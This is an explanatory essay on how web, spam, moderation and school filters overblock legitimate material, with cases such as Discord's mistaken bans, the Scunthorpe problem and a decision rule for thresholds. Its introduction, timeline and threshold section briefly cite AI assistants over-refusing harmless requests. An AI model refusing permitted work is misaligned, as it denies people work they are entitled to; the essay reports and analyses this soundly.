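# How protective filters and rules have blocked legitimate use, and what that suggests for AI assistants

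## What overblocking is and when it counts as overcorrection

Overblocking happens when a safeguard against harm blocks legitimate use. Web filters, spam filters, copyright takedown systems and social networks' moderation software all do it to some degree, and so do safety rules outside computing, such as those for approving medicines. More recently, AI assistants have done it by refusing harmless requests.

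In a fairly typical case from July 2026, a user of Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, posted a screenshot from the game Minecraft and was permanently banned for posting child sexual abuse material. This is the user's own version, reported in Dellinger's (2026) *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, but Discord's explanation is consistent with it. The company's systems compare uploads with known harmful images and flag close matches, some of which are innocent. The software should then pause the user's uploads while a member of staff checks the image, but a bug banned the user instead. The same bug kept the bans in place even after staff had cleared the users, according to the company statement that a forum user, donn, copied in full in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. The bug had banned about 8,200 accounts since May, and it banned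 another 200 in a single weekend. Images of grids, such as chessboards, explain only those last 200, although some coverage blamed them for all the bans. The apology from Discord's technology chief, in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, attributed the rest to "other benign images".

### The basic terms

The Minecraft screenshot was a false positive, a legitimate item or request that a safeguard blocks. A false negative is a harmful item or request that a safeguard lets through. Many automated safeguards score each item for how suspicious it looks and block everything above a set score, called the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a safeguard stricter. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

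Suppose 10,000 messages pass through a filter and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. The filter scores each message from 0 to 100, and its operator can choose between two thresholds. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Threshold at 80 | Threshold at 60 (stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked | 90 | 95 |
| Harmful messages let through (false negatives) | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless messages blocked (false positives) | 198 | 495 |
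| Harmless messages let through | 9,702 | 9,405 |

With the threshold at 80, this looks like a good filter. It stops 90% of the harmful messages and only 2% of the harmless ones. But of the 288 messages it blocks, 198, more than two-thirds, are harmless. This happens without any fault in the filter, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so 2% of the harmless messages is more than 90% of the harmful ones.

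*Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* (Resnick, Hansen and Richardson, 2004) describes a hypothetical filter that misclassifies 1% of bad websites and 1% of acceptable ones. Acceptable sites make up 1% of what this filter blocks in one test set, but 50% in another set with a higher concentration of acceptable sites.

People who argue about filters often confuse two rates of false positives. Someone sending a harmless message needs to know the 2% chance that it will be blocked, while anyone treating a block as evidence against a person needs to know that two-thirds of blocks are mistaken. Resnick and colleagues discuss a school that monitors blocked pages to catch pupils breaking its rules, but the point applies equally to a chat service that bans people over a match. Discord had human review for this reason, but the bug made it ineffective.

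### Four things that complaints run together

"The filter blocked something harmless" can describe at least three different situations, some of which may not be faults. People often include a fourth, in which nothing is blocked.

- A rule misapplied: SurfControl, a web filter for schools, filed a primer on punctuation under "Adult/Sexually Explicit".
- A rule drawn too wide: a US law against videos of animal cruelty, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2010, could also have punished people who filmed lawful hunting.
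- A safety margin, meaning a band of probably harmless requests blocked on purpose so that fewer harmful ones are missed: N2H2 Bess, another school filter, had a category for all online shops, on the ground that many of them also gave access to things like weapons or pornography.
- A chilling effect, meaning legitimate activity that people give up for fear of being blocked or punished: readers viewed less privacy-sensitive material after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance.

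The hunting example comes from Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect*, and the two school filters from a study by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group with a long record of campaigning against internet censorship. EFF (2003) searched for topics that US states require schools to teach and checked which of the resulting pages the two products blocked. Depending on the product, between a third and a half of the blocked pages were in the wrong category. The Children's Internet Protection Act, passed in 2000, made filters a condition of some federal funding for schools and libraries, but 97 to 99% of the blocked pages fell outside what it required schools to block. So roughly half or more of the blocked pages were correctly categorized and still contained nothing the law was aimed at. More accurate software would still have blocked those pages. To unblock them, someone would have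 had to decide that a category such as free web hosting or online shopping was not a good enough reason to block a page.

A school may have its own reasons to keep pupils off shopping sites, and EFF conceded that its legal standard left this open. But it objected to blocking the whole shopping category when a shop that sells weapons could be blocked under "Weapons". Presumably the category was blocked because sorting shops one by one takes a lot of work and some would slip through. That is the usual argument for a safety margin, and it can be a good one. A broad rule is a safety margin, rather than a rule drawn too wide, if somebody has seen how much legitimate use it blocks and accepted that loss. From the outside the two can look identical, and an operator under criticism has an obvious motive to call an overly broad rule a safety margin.

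The term "chilling effect" comes from American free-speech law, where the classic treatment is Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Lawyers use it for the effects of government action, and Youn (2013) defines it as the indirect deterrence of a speaker from exercising First Amendment rights. Jon Penney, whose finding about the Snowden revelations appears in Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026), uses it more broadly, for people's tendency to censor or restrain themselves when they perceive a threat. The broader sense is the one needed here. Unlike a block, a chilling effect cannot be remedied by an appeal. In a Supreme Court case about a Louisiana law, Justice William Brennan argued that a right of appeal might protect the defendants but would do nothing for third parties who kept quiet in the meantime (Free Speech Center, *Chilling effect*).

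People can also be deterred from legitimate use by a threat they have misunderstood. In November 2026 a developer posted that Google had banned his account while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Google called the suspension a mistake by its systems for detecting hijacked accounts and said it had nothing to do with AI use. By then, many developers were saying they would keep Gemini, Google's AI model, away from their main accounts, Sharma (2026) reported in *A Google account ban just went viral*. One said it would be months before he considered a Google model again. If they meant it, this one false positive deterred much more legitimate activity than the ban itself blocked, and most of that loss will never appear in any log of blocked accounts.

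### When overblocking becomes overcorrection

All four of these hinder legitimate use, but that alone does not make a safeguard too strict, because almost any safeguard that stops some harm will also stop some legitimate use. Tightening a safeguard is an overcorrection when the extra legitimate use it blocks outweighs the extra harm it prevents.

In the invented table, lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 stops 5 more harmful messages and blocks 297 more harmless ones, or about 59 harmless messages for each extra harmful one. The stricter filter's overall ratio is much lower, about 5 to 1 (495 wrong blocks against 95 right ones), because the looser setting already caught 90 of those 95 harmful messages. Someone who looked only at the overall ratio might think it tolerable and miss how bad the change in threshold was.

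Whether 59 to 1 is too much depends on the messages. If the harmful ones are advertisements for fake watches and the harmless ones include job offers, the tightening was plainly an overcorrection. If each harmful message would have emptied a pensioner's bank account and each harmless one arrives an hour late, it probably was not. Data can establish the ratio, but not how much weight to give each kind of message. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* comes from a research group whose published figures on how often filters blocked health information were questioned by few people, yet both supporters and opponents of filtering claimed them as support.

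This is also why a total count of wrong blocks is little help in judging whether a filter is too strict. Discord's 8,400 bans affected about 1 in 24,000 of its users, based on the figure of 200 million a month in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. Neither number shows whether Discord's matching was too strict, because neither includes the abuse material that the same matching caught. In the court case over the Children's Internet Protection Act, one researcher presented 6,777 blocked websites, and a second judged that about two-thirds of them should have been open. But the first researcher had tested more than 500,000 addresses to find them, and Resnick and colleagues point out that the share of acceptable sites blocked may have been under 1%. They add that nobody can be sure, because the study was designed to find errors, not to measure how common they were.

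The Discord bans were overblocking but hardly overcorrection, because nobody had decided to tighten anything. The bans that stayed in place after staff had cleared the users prevented no harm, so there was no trade-off to misjudge. A safety margin, by contrast, overblocks by design and may well pass the test. By the same test, a safeguard is too lax if tightening it one more step would stop a lot of harm and add only a handful of wrong blocks.

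### Why wrong blocks are hard to see

Applying the test requires figures for both sides, and the figure for blocked legitimate use is often missing or far too low. Someone whose web page fails to load or whose email goes unanswered may not know that a filter is responsible. Those who do know often find it easier to go elsewhere than to complain.

Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, built a tool that lets people check whether British internet providers' adult-content filters block a website and ask the provider to unblock it. *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*, the group's 2019 report, counted 1,881 such requests since 2017. More than 1,300 led to successful complaints, so most of the people who complained were right. The group's database held more than 760,000 blocked sites, or about 400 for every request. Most of the sites nobody asked to unblock may well be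 pornography, correctly blocked, so the gap doesn't measure hidden errors, but it does show that an operator would learn little by waiting for complaints.

Complaints also need public attention to be effective. Discord's staff had been clearing wrongly banned users since May, so the company already had evidence of a fault, but the bans stood until a burst of them in one weekend drew attention on social media. "We should have caught this sooner," the company said. The developer with the banned Google account was back within a day, but millions of people had seen his post and a member of Google's AI division had publicly promised to fix the problem. Sharma notes that most people in his position have only the appeal form. A father whom Gizmodo calls Mark used that form in 2021, after Google disabled his account over photographs of his toddler that the family had taken for a doctor, and Google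 rejected his appeal.

Harmful material that a filter misses gets into the news more easily than legitimate material that it blocks. In the late 1990s David Burt, a librarian in Oregon, used freedom-of-information requests to collect cases of people viewing indecent material on library computers. A conservative campaign group published the collection as *Dangerous Access*. According to Smith (2025), in *Over-Filtering The Internet*, Burt's work helped drive the passage of the Children's Internet Protection Act, and the Supreme Court cited the report when it upheld the law in 2003. Critics of filters publicized wrongly blocked pages too, through a website called Peacefire, for nearly twenty years. But legislators can act on a story about a child who sees pornography in a library. There is no such story when a pupil never finds a page about theatre standards, which one of the school filters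 in the EFF study had classed as pornography, and the pupil may not even know that the page exists.

### The main episodes in order

- 1970s: Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration argue that its strict approval rules keep useful medicines from patients. Biologists pause some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and the US government issues strict rules for them in 1976, which it later loosens.
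- Mid-1990s: The first web filters for families go on sale. One of them, SurfWatch, blocks a White House page about the Clinton and Gore families because its address contains the word "couples". In 1996 the internet provider AOL turns away residents of the English town of Scunthorpe because of four letters in its name.
- 1998: A US copyright law encourages websites to remove material promptly when a rights holder complains.
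- 2000 to 2003: Congress passes the Children's Internet Protection Act, and the Supreme Court upholds it.
- 2019: Open Rights Group reports on errors in British internet providers' filters.
- 2020: Social networks rely more on automated moderation during the pandemic. York and McSherry (2020), in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, set out their conditions in the title.
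- 2023 onwards: Researchers begin to test AI assistants systematically for over-refusal, the refusal of requests that are in fact harmless.
- 2026: Discord bans some 8,400 accounts by mistake between May and July. From June, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an AI model from the company Anthropic, provide the most recent case.

These are selected cases that left good records, often because the error was absurd or the victim well connected, so they don't show how often safeguards in general go wrong. Familiar stories can also be out of date. Well into the 2000s, people described web filters as blocking any page with "sex" in its title. The National Research Council's *A Critique of Filtering* (2002) noted that this had been inaccurate for years, since the most popular programs worked mainly from lists of sites.

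## Choosing what a filter looks for

A filter detects harm indirectly, by looking for a proxy, an easily detected feature such as a word that stands in for the harm. It overblocks when that feature appears without the harm. Filters have mainly used three kinds of proxy: words on a list, the category of a website, and patterns that software learns from labelled examples. The later kinds are less crude, but they have introduced new errors, and the errors of word lists have not entirely disappeared.

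### Word lists

In April 1996, Doug Blackie tried to open an AOL account, but the registration program would not accept his surname together with his home town, Scunthorpe. The simplest word filters use substring matching. The program compares a banned string of letters with the start of the text, then moves along one letter at a time until it finds a match or runs out of text. It ignores where words begin and end. The second to fifth letters of "Scunthorpe" spell an obscenity, so the second comparison would have produced a match.

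According to RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about computer hazards, AOL's staff in Dublin found that Blackie could register if he spelled the town "Sconthorpe", and the company announced that it would call the town that from then on. A spokeswoman told the local newspaper that AOL was working on a fix (Tedium, 2016). Readers of RISKS Digest soon noticed that the new spelling contained a French vulgarity with the same meaning. Another reader wrote that the "am" in "America", part of AOL's full name, means the same thing in Turkish. People still call this type of error the Scunthorpe problem.

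Yahoo Mail's filter altered messages instead of blocking them. Hackers could hide scripts in formatted email, so the filter replaced certain words that are also commands in JavaScript, a programming language for web pages. It changed "eval" to "review", which turned "medieval" into "medireview" and "evaluate" into "reviewuate". Users had noticed by autumn 2000, but Yahoo hadn't told anyone about the substitutions, and many people never found out. In July 2002 the newsletter Need To Know, quoted in Farber's (2002) *Yahoo's editing word corruption*, counted 1,150 instances of "medireview" on the web, some of them in university papers and book reviews.

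The mockery led Yahoo to change its filter within a week. Computerworld's *Yahoo reevaluates its mail filters* reported that the new filter looked for "eval" only as a separate word, so "medieval" and "retrieval" came through intact. But it now turned "expression" into "_expression", and matching whole words could not prevent this because the suspicious command is also an ordinary word. CBS News' *Yahoo! Can Make You Seem Like Yo-Yo* reported that Microsoft's Hotmail had avoided the problem by blocking pieces of code and leaving the wording of messages alone. Code that could run was much closer to the actual danger than a word it might contain.

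The British Parliament switched on a filter against obscene email on 13 January 2003. According to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, the filter was supposed to let a few mild expletives through and block only messages with "a high proportion of the most offensive obscenities". Within weeks it had stopped seven legitimate emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which was then before Parliament and was hard to discuss without naming the offences. It also stopped a Liberal Democrat consultation paper on censorship, according to The Register's *Plaid up in arms as Commons spam filter bans Welsh* (2003). Meanwhile, one MP complained that as many investment scams and Viagra advertisements were arriving as before, since many of them contained no rude words. The filter was never meant to catch other spam, but his complaint shows how little of the unwanted mail could be caught by searching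 for obscene words.

In three weeks the filter blocked 3,465 of 555,000 emails, and the helpdesk received 29 requests to release one. From these figures the House of Commons authorities estimated in Hansard that the filter had wrongly delayed about one email in 20,000. That is a minimum, since many wrong blocks never lead to a complaint. Still, the system notified every sender whose email it blocked, which many filters don't do, and staff adjusted it once they heard about the bill. The Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru complained that the filter was also stopping emails in Welsh, but the authorities denied this.

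Two standard repairs for word lists are whole-word matching and an allowlist, a list of exceptions that the filter lets through. Whole-word matching stops a filter from blocking "Scunthorpe", but it still blocks legitimate uses of a listed word. In 1995 AOL banned "breast" from its public discussion areas, and it relented only after several days of protest by breast cancer patients (ACLU's *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995)). Single words like this later triggered refusals in AI models. Whole-word matching also relies on spaces, which web addresses and hashtags lack. For this reason, filters in schools and libraries blocked RomansInSussex.co.uk, a Roman history site for schoolchildren.

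An allowlist can fix any of these cases, but only after somebody has run into it. In 2008 the New Zealand town of Whakatāne found that its own free wireless service blocked searches for its name. The filter compared the sounds of words, and in Māori "wh" is usually pronounced like an "f". The town added its name to the allowlist. But new names keep arriving. In May 2020 Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, dominated the political news for almost a week, but Twitter's pornography filter kept his name off its list of trending topics. Misspellings such as "#cummnings" trended instead, according to a Guardian report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*. AOL's users had learned the same workaround 24 years earlier, writing "Sconthorpe" for Scunthorpe.

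### Site categories

A web filter can sort whole sites into categories, such as "Pornography" or "Alcohol", and let the operator choose which to block, rather than judge words one at a time. In 2013 the British government persuaded the country's four largest internet providers, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, to offer such filters for the whole home. Mobile networks already had them, often switched on by default. The providers paid suppliers such as Symantec to categorize sites, and the suppliers relied heavily on software because reviewing every site by hand would have cost too much. The filters therefore used the words on a page as a proxy for the category, and the category as a proxy for harm to a child.

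The largest public test of these filters is the 2019 study by Open Rights Group, which conducted some of its interviews jointly with Top10VPN, a VPN review website. For each provider, the group's software requested sites over two lines, one with the filter on and one with it off. The group tested more than 35 million domains across 15 fixed and mobile networks, and 760,000 of them, or roughly 2%, were blocked by at least one filter.

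The blocked sites include pornography and more than 10,000 sites that match the word "casino". Many parents would presumably want a filter to block most of the casino matches. To find likely mistakes, the group searched the titles and descriptions of blocked sites for innocent keywords and left out results with terms typical of pornography. It verified only some of the resulting lists.

| Kind of site | Found in the search | Still blocked by at least one network | Verified |
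|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings and wedding photographers | 4,506 | 1,718 | No |
| Photography | 1,858 | 732 | No |
| Addiction support | 185 | 91 | Yes |
| Schools | 161 | 23 | Yes |
| LGBTQ+ | 114 | 39 | Yes |
| Counselling and mental health | 112 | 77 | Yes |
| Drain unblocking | 107 | 3 | No |
| Domestic violence and sexual abuse support | 59 | 14 | Yes |

The group guessed, plausibly, that the filters blocked sites about drains because they treated "unblock" as a sign of a service for evading filters. It could not explain why wedding sites were blocked. Some of the other errors came from old labels. An address that once hosted pornography could stay on the list after a new owner took it over, so a business could be blocked before it opened.

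The blocks on school sites are perhaps the least excusable. Only British schools can register an address ending in .sch.uk, so a filter can easily use the ending as nearly perfect evidence that a site is suitable for children. The group still found 34 such sites that filters had blocked at some point, and 24 of them remained blocked in March 2019, half of them only on BT's "Strict" setting. The suppliers had apparently put their effort into finding signs of harm and had not used the address ending to recognize safe sites.

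Other blocks followed the rules exactly. Several providers blocked "Alcohol and Tobacco" as a category, which included village pubs, French vineyards and nearly every website of the Campaign for Real Ale, a club for beer drinkers. Open Rights Group accepts that such blocks may be within policy but objects to the policy because children can't buy beer from a pub's website. The blocking was also inconsistent. BT and TalkTalk unblocked one pub on request but refused to unblock another less than 30 miles away. Symantec labelled the same seller of cannabidiol, a legal cannabis extract, as "drugs" for one provider but not for another. The four mobile networks all claimed to follow a single set of standards from the British Board of Film Classification, but all four blocked only about 72,000 of the roughly 174,000 domains that at least one of them blocked. Each disagreement suggests that somebody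 made an error, but the error could equally be a network's failure to block a site.

Open Rights Group estimated the number of errors from the providers' own claim that they misclassified 0.01% of sites. The group applied this rate to the roughly 23 million sites it had tested on each of the four big home networks and got about 2,300 errors per network. On BT's network, that would be less than 1% of the 284,000 blocks. But the estimate depends on the providers' claim being accurate, and their rate presumably covers harmful sites that the filters missed as well as harmless ones that they blocked. The sample consisted of sites that users had submitted or the group had indexed, with a British slant. The keyword searches suggest that 0.01% is too low, since they found 1,718 possible wrongful blocks among wedding businesses alone, although nobody had verified these and they were spread over more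 than four networks. The estimate is best read as what the providers' own claim implies, which is that they were blocking or missing thousands of sites by mistake.

### Learned classifiers

Social networks have too many posts for anyone to keep a list of them, so they use classifiers, automated systems that sort posts into classes such as abusive and acceptable. To build one, people label thousands of example posts, and software finds the features that best predict the labels, so nobody chooses the proxy. If the labellers tend to mark a certain way of speaking as offensive, the classifier will treat it as a sign of offence.

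In 2019 two research teams showed that this had happened to African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. Four collections came from other researchers and one from Davidson's own earlier work. The team then took tweets from two groups of American users, whom an earlier project had separated by how closely their language matched that of mostly black or mostly white neighbourhoods. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and compared how often each classifier flagged the two groups' tweets.

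The widest gap came from Davidson's own collection. The classifier trained on it flagged 17.3% of the tweets in the black-aligned group as offensive, against 6.5% in the white-aligned group, and 4.9% against 1.9% as hate speech. The people who labelled that collection were specifically told not to judge a tweet by any single word, but this evidently didn't prevent the gap. A classifier trained on another collection flagged 17.8% of black-aligned tweets and 8.0% of white-aligned tweets as abuse, while a third flagged only 3.2% and 2.3% as harassment. Black-aligned tweets were flagged more often in nine of the eleven comparisons. One of the other two showed no significant difference, and in the other, for racism, white-aligned tweets were flagged more often.

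These are rates of flagging, and nobody had checked which flagged tweets were abusive, so the black-aligned group could have posted more abuse. The researchers thought this unlikely for racist abuse at least, since African Americans are more often its targets. When they compared only tweets containing a particular slur or swear word, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. So the original difference came only partly from how often each group used certain words, including a racial slur that black speakers often use in a friendly way. The researchers had built the classifiers themselves, and they were basic, so the numbers can't be applied to the systems Twitter or Facebook was running.

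The other team, led by Maarten Sap, also tested the labellers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports the team's finding that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the team told them its probable dialect. This is good evidence that at least some of the labels were wrong and that the classifiers were reproducing the mistake. A later study by Sap's group found that labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated African American English as more toxic and anti-black language as less toxic.

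Later work has found the problem in other places. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) re-examined one of the five collections and identified two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, one of them strongly associated with African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that the filters used to clean up training text for language models disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. If so, the filters are discarding examples from which later software might have learned that the dialect is harmless. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Those models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on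 African American English than on mainstream white English.

More examples help, but mainly with common uses. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, includes harmless swearing and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. Four systems handled the harmless swearing almost perfectly but were right about the reclaimed slurs only about 18 to 40% of the time. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, in which harmless swearing is common and reclaimed slurs are rare.

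In October 2026, three researchers tested five systems in eleven languages, from a plain keyword list to two current moderation models. They measured how well each system separated harmful messages from harmless ones that resembled them, and compared it with an individual native speaker. The system did worse than the speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened. Two of the researchers work for a company, Tuteliq. The three favor systems that judge what a message does instead of how it looks, but this remedy is still untested.

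### How much to block at once

Besides choosing what a filter looks for, somebody has to decide whether a match blocks the page, the site or the whole server. A bad decision here can do more damage than a bad detector.

On 5 December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that compiles a list of child abuse material for internet providers to block, added two Wikipedia pages to its list. One was the article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, and the other described its cover, which shows a naked girl of ten. Although the block covered only two pages, it disrupted Wikipedia for most of the country. To check each request against the list, the providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few intermediate computers. Wikipedia normally tells anonymous users apart by their network addresses, and millions of people now appeared to share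 a handful of them, so blocking one vandal could block everyone on the same provider. Wikipedia therefore stopped anonymous editing from six providers, which served about 95% of British home users, and many registered editors had to ask for access again. The image file remained accessible throughout. The foundation reversed its decision after four days, citing the context, the age of the picture and its wide availability.

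In Australia, a regulator blocked too much because it targeted numerical server addresses, which hosting companies often assign to many sites at once. In 2013 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's financial regulator, asked internet providers to block the address of a site running an investment fraud. This also blocked about 1,200 other sites, including that of the Melbourne Free University, a community education project. The regulator later disclosed that another of its requests had blocked an address shared by some 250,000 sites, nearly all of them without real content. More accurate fraud detection would not have saved any of these sites, because the regulator had been right about the fraud.

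Encryption has since narrowed the options. On an encrypted connection, a provider can see which site a customer is visiting but not which page, so it has to block the whole site or none of it. The British providers mostly chose not to block very large sites. When Open Rights Group checked, only BT's "Strict" setting blocked the main addresses of Twitter and Reddit, though both carried pornography. But providers do block the whole of a small site over one doubtful page. Filters also sometimes block a server that supplies images or data to other services, which forced the makers of one mobile app to move quickly to new addresses.

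### Who bears the errors

A site for rape survivors has to use the word "rape", and a sex therapist has to write about sex. Filters are likely to wrongly block people more often when their ordinary vocabulary overlaps with what the filter targets. Researchers saw this with sexual health pages in 2002. Of the 857 domains that people reported through Open Rights Group's tool from July 2017, 122 belonged to counselling, support and mental health services, and 40 were LGBTQ+ sites. These reports come from people who were looking for such cases, so they don't measure how common the errors are. The group's test of about 9,000 Scottish charity websites gives a better indication. Around 50 were blocked by at least one provider, whereas at the providers' claimed error rate, each should have misclassified about one of the 9,000. The blocked sites included a Dundee project for young people with questions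 about their sexuality and a Glasgow service for young women who had survived rape or abuse.

A filter can therefore have a low error rate on average but a high one for some people, and the harm to them can be serious. Three networks blocked the site of Michael Stock, a sex and relationship therapist. He told the group that people take up to three years on average to contact someone like him. Some of his clients fear that they will commit a sexual offence and want help before they do. In their case, blocking the site may have undermined the safety that the filters were meant to provide.

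Human review does not always remove the bias. One provider reviewed Feeld, a dating app for polyamorous couples, and kept it under "pornography" because it catered to "alternative sexual preferences", although the site contained no pornography. Learned classifiers can show similar bias. Sabadin and colleagues describe a study of prominent American drag queens, which found that a widely used scoring service rated many of their Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists because it scored their playful mutual insults as real ones. Filters can also treat small shops more strictly than large ones. BT and Plusnet blocked an online gay bookshop whose owner pointed out that Amazon sold the same books, and filters blocked specialist wine merchants but not supermarkets selling the same bottles.

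Better word matching would help very few of these people, and some distinctions are not in the words. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". From an unknown adult, it may be the start of sexual grooming, while from an older sibling it may be about a surprise present. To tell the two apart, a filter would need information about who is writing and what they have said before. Using that information costs more per decision and means reading far more of everyone's private conversations. Anyone who sets up a filter has to choose between a cheap proxy, whose mistakes will fall on largely predictable groups, and a more discerning filter that costs more and intrudes more on everyone.

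## Setting how strict the filter is

Whatever proxy a filter uses, somebody has to decide how suspicious an item must look before the filter blocks it. The standard answer in decision theory depends on how likely the item is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The rule

Suppose a filter estimates that a message has a probability *p* of being harmful. If the filter blocks the message, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If it lets the message through, it makes a mistake with probability *p*. Call the cost of a wrong block *W* and the cost of a miss *M*. The expected cost of blocking is then (1 − *p*) × *W*, and the expected cost of letting the message through is *p* × *M*. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. Dividing both sides by *M* and by 1 − *p* gives:

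*p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *M*

The filter should block a message when the odds that it is harmful exceed the harm of blocking a legitimate message divided by the harm of letting a harmful one through.

Spam is a mild harm, and losing a real message is usually worse than receiving an advertisement. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a 2000 workshop paper by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, works through three cases. In the first, the filter deletes whatever it blocks. They treated losing a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as receiving a spam message, so the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is spam is above 99.9%. In the second, the filter returns the message with an apology and a private address to which the sender can repost it. A wrong block then causes only some extra work, so they lowered the ratio to 9 and the threshold to 90%. In the third,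 the filter only labels suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox, so neither mistake is much worse than the other and the threshold falls to 50%.

The three cases differ only in what happens to a blocked message. By the same reasoning, a library can justify using a stricter filter if its users can easily get a page unblocked.

The team's test collection held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. At the 999 ratio, deleting one legitimate message is worse than letting all 481 spam messages through, so a filter that made this mistake even once would be worse than no filter. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* concludes that the type of learned filter it evaluated was not viable if it deleted what it blocked, but was worth having if senders could recover from a block.

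When the harm is grave, a miss is worse than a wrong block. If it is 999 times as bad, the filter should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 999 in 1,000 of the items just above that threshold would be harmless, but blocking them would still be the right policy. This is the argument for a safety margin, whether in a school filter or around an AI model such as Claude Fable 5.

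The stricter threshold in the earlier example blocks another 59 harmless messages for each extra harmful one it catches, so by the same rule it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 59 times as bad as a wrong block.

In practice, all of these numbers are uncertain. Androutsopoulos and colleagues note that the rule gives the best results only to the extent that the filter's probabilities are accurate, and small probabilities are hard to check. If a filter puts the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, it will block about 100 times as many harmless items per harmful one as its operator meant to accept. It is even harder to estimate how bad each kind of mistake would be, and anyone free to choose *M* can justify almost any amount of blocking by making the feared harm large enough.

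### What stricter settings cost in one study

In December 2002 the medical journal JAMA published a study by Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues that tested pornography filters at different settings to see how much health information they blocked. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, paid $200,000 for the study. The foundation had a stake in the results because, according to Associated Press' *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites*, it published sexual health information and wanted to know how much of that information filters kept from students and library users.

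The researchers watched 12 teenagers carry out 69 health searches and built a simulation of how teenagers search. They then ran 30 search terms, 24 of them on health topics, through six popular search engines and collected 3,987 web addresses. According to EmpowHER, a health website, 2,467 of the sites had health information, 516 had pornography and 1,004 had neither. Sites with both were counted as pornography. The researchers tested seven filtering products on these sites, six for schools and libraries and one for homes, at two or three settings each.

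The loosest setting blocked only pornography. The intermediate one, modelled on a statewide school network, added subjects such as nudity, drugs and weapons. The strictest covered every category that a school or library might plausibly block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating, according to The Communication Initiative's *See No Evil*, a summary of the Kaiser report on the study. The table gives the averages across products, from which the number of extra sites blocked at each step is calculated.

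| | Loosest | Intermediate | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health sites blocked | 1.4% | 5% | 24% |
| Pornography sites blocked | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| Extra health sites blocked, compared with the previous setting | – | about 89 | about 469 |
| Extra pornography sites blocked, compared with the previous setting | – | about 15 | about 5 |
| Extra health sites per extra pornography site | – | about 6 | about 90 |

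By the decision rule, moving from the loosest setting to the intermediate one is worthwhile if missing a pornography site is at least 6 times as bad as blocking a health site. Moving from the intermediate setting to the strictest is worthwhile only if missing a pornography site is at least 90 times as bad. The overall totals don't show this. At the strictest setting, the filters blocked about 592 health sites and 470 pornography sites, a ratio of only about 1.3 to one.

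These counts come from rounded percentages. The true figures behind 90% and 91% could be almost two points apart or hardly apart at all, so the ratio of 90 to 1 isn't exact. But rounding can't account for the gap between the two steps, because the first blocked at most about 10 more health sites for each additional pornography site, and the second blocked at least 43.

The ratios also depend on the mix of sites, which came from the researchers' choice of search terms. With the same blocking rates but equal numbers of health and pornography sites, the first step would have blocked about 1.2 extra health sites for each extra pornography site, and the second about 19. With 99 health sites to every pornography site, those figures would have been about 120 and 1,900. In any mix, the second step blocks about 16 times as many extra health sites per extra pornography site as the first.

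Blocking rates also vary with the sample. Resnick, a paid expert for the library in the later case *Bradburn et al v. North Central Regional Library District*, reported that its filter made fewer errors on popular sites. He had expected this because the supplier would put more effort into classifying them. The EFF study of topics that schools had to teach used different sites from the JAMA study and found a similar pattern. It estimated that filters would block 0.5 to 5% of search results on those topics at the loosest settings in common use, and 70% or more at the strictest settings.

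The JAMA figures understate the benefits of the strictest setting, because its extra categories were never meant to catch pornography. A school that switches on "tobacco" wants to block tobacco sites, and the table doesn't count those blocks as successes. The 90 to 1 trade-off therefore applies to someone whose only aim is to keep out pornography. But many schools, libraries and parents did use the most restrictive level to block sexual content, according to InternetNews' *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content*.

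### Why the setting mattered more than the product

The researchers concluded that the blocking of health pages depended more on the setting than on the product. This is probably because a setting on these filters was mostly a list of categories to block. A page about drug addiction was unlikely to be blocked by any of the products when only the pornography category was switched on, but any of them could block it once "drugs" was added, however well they recognized pornography.

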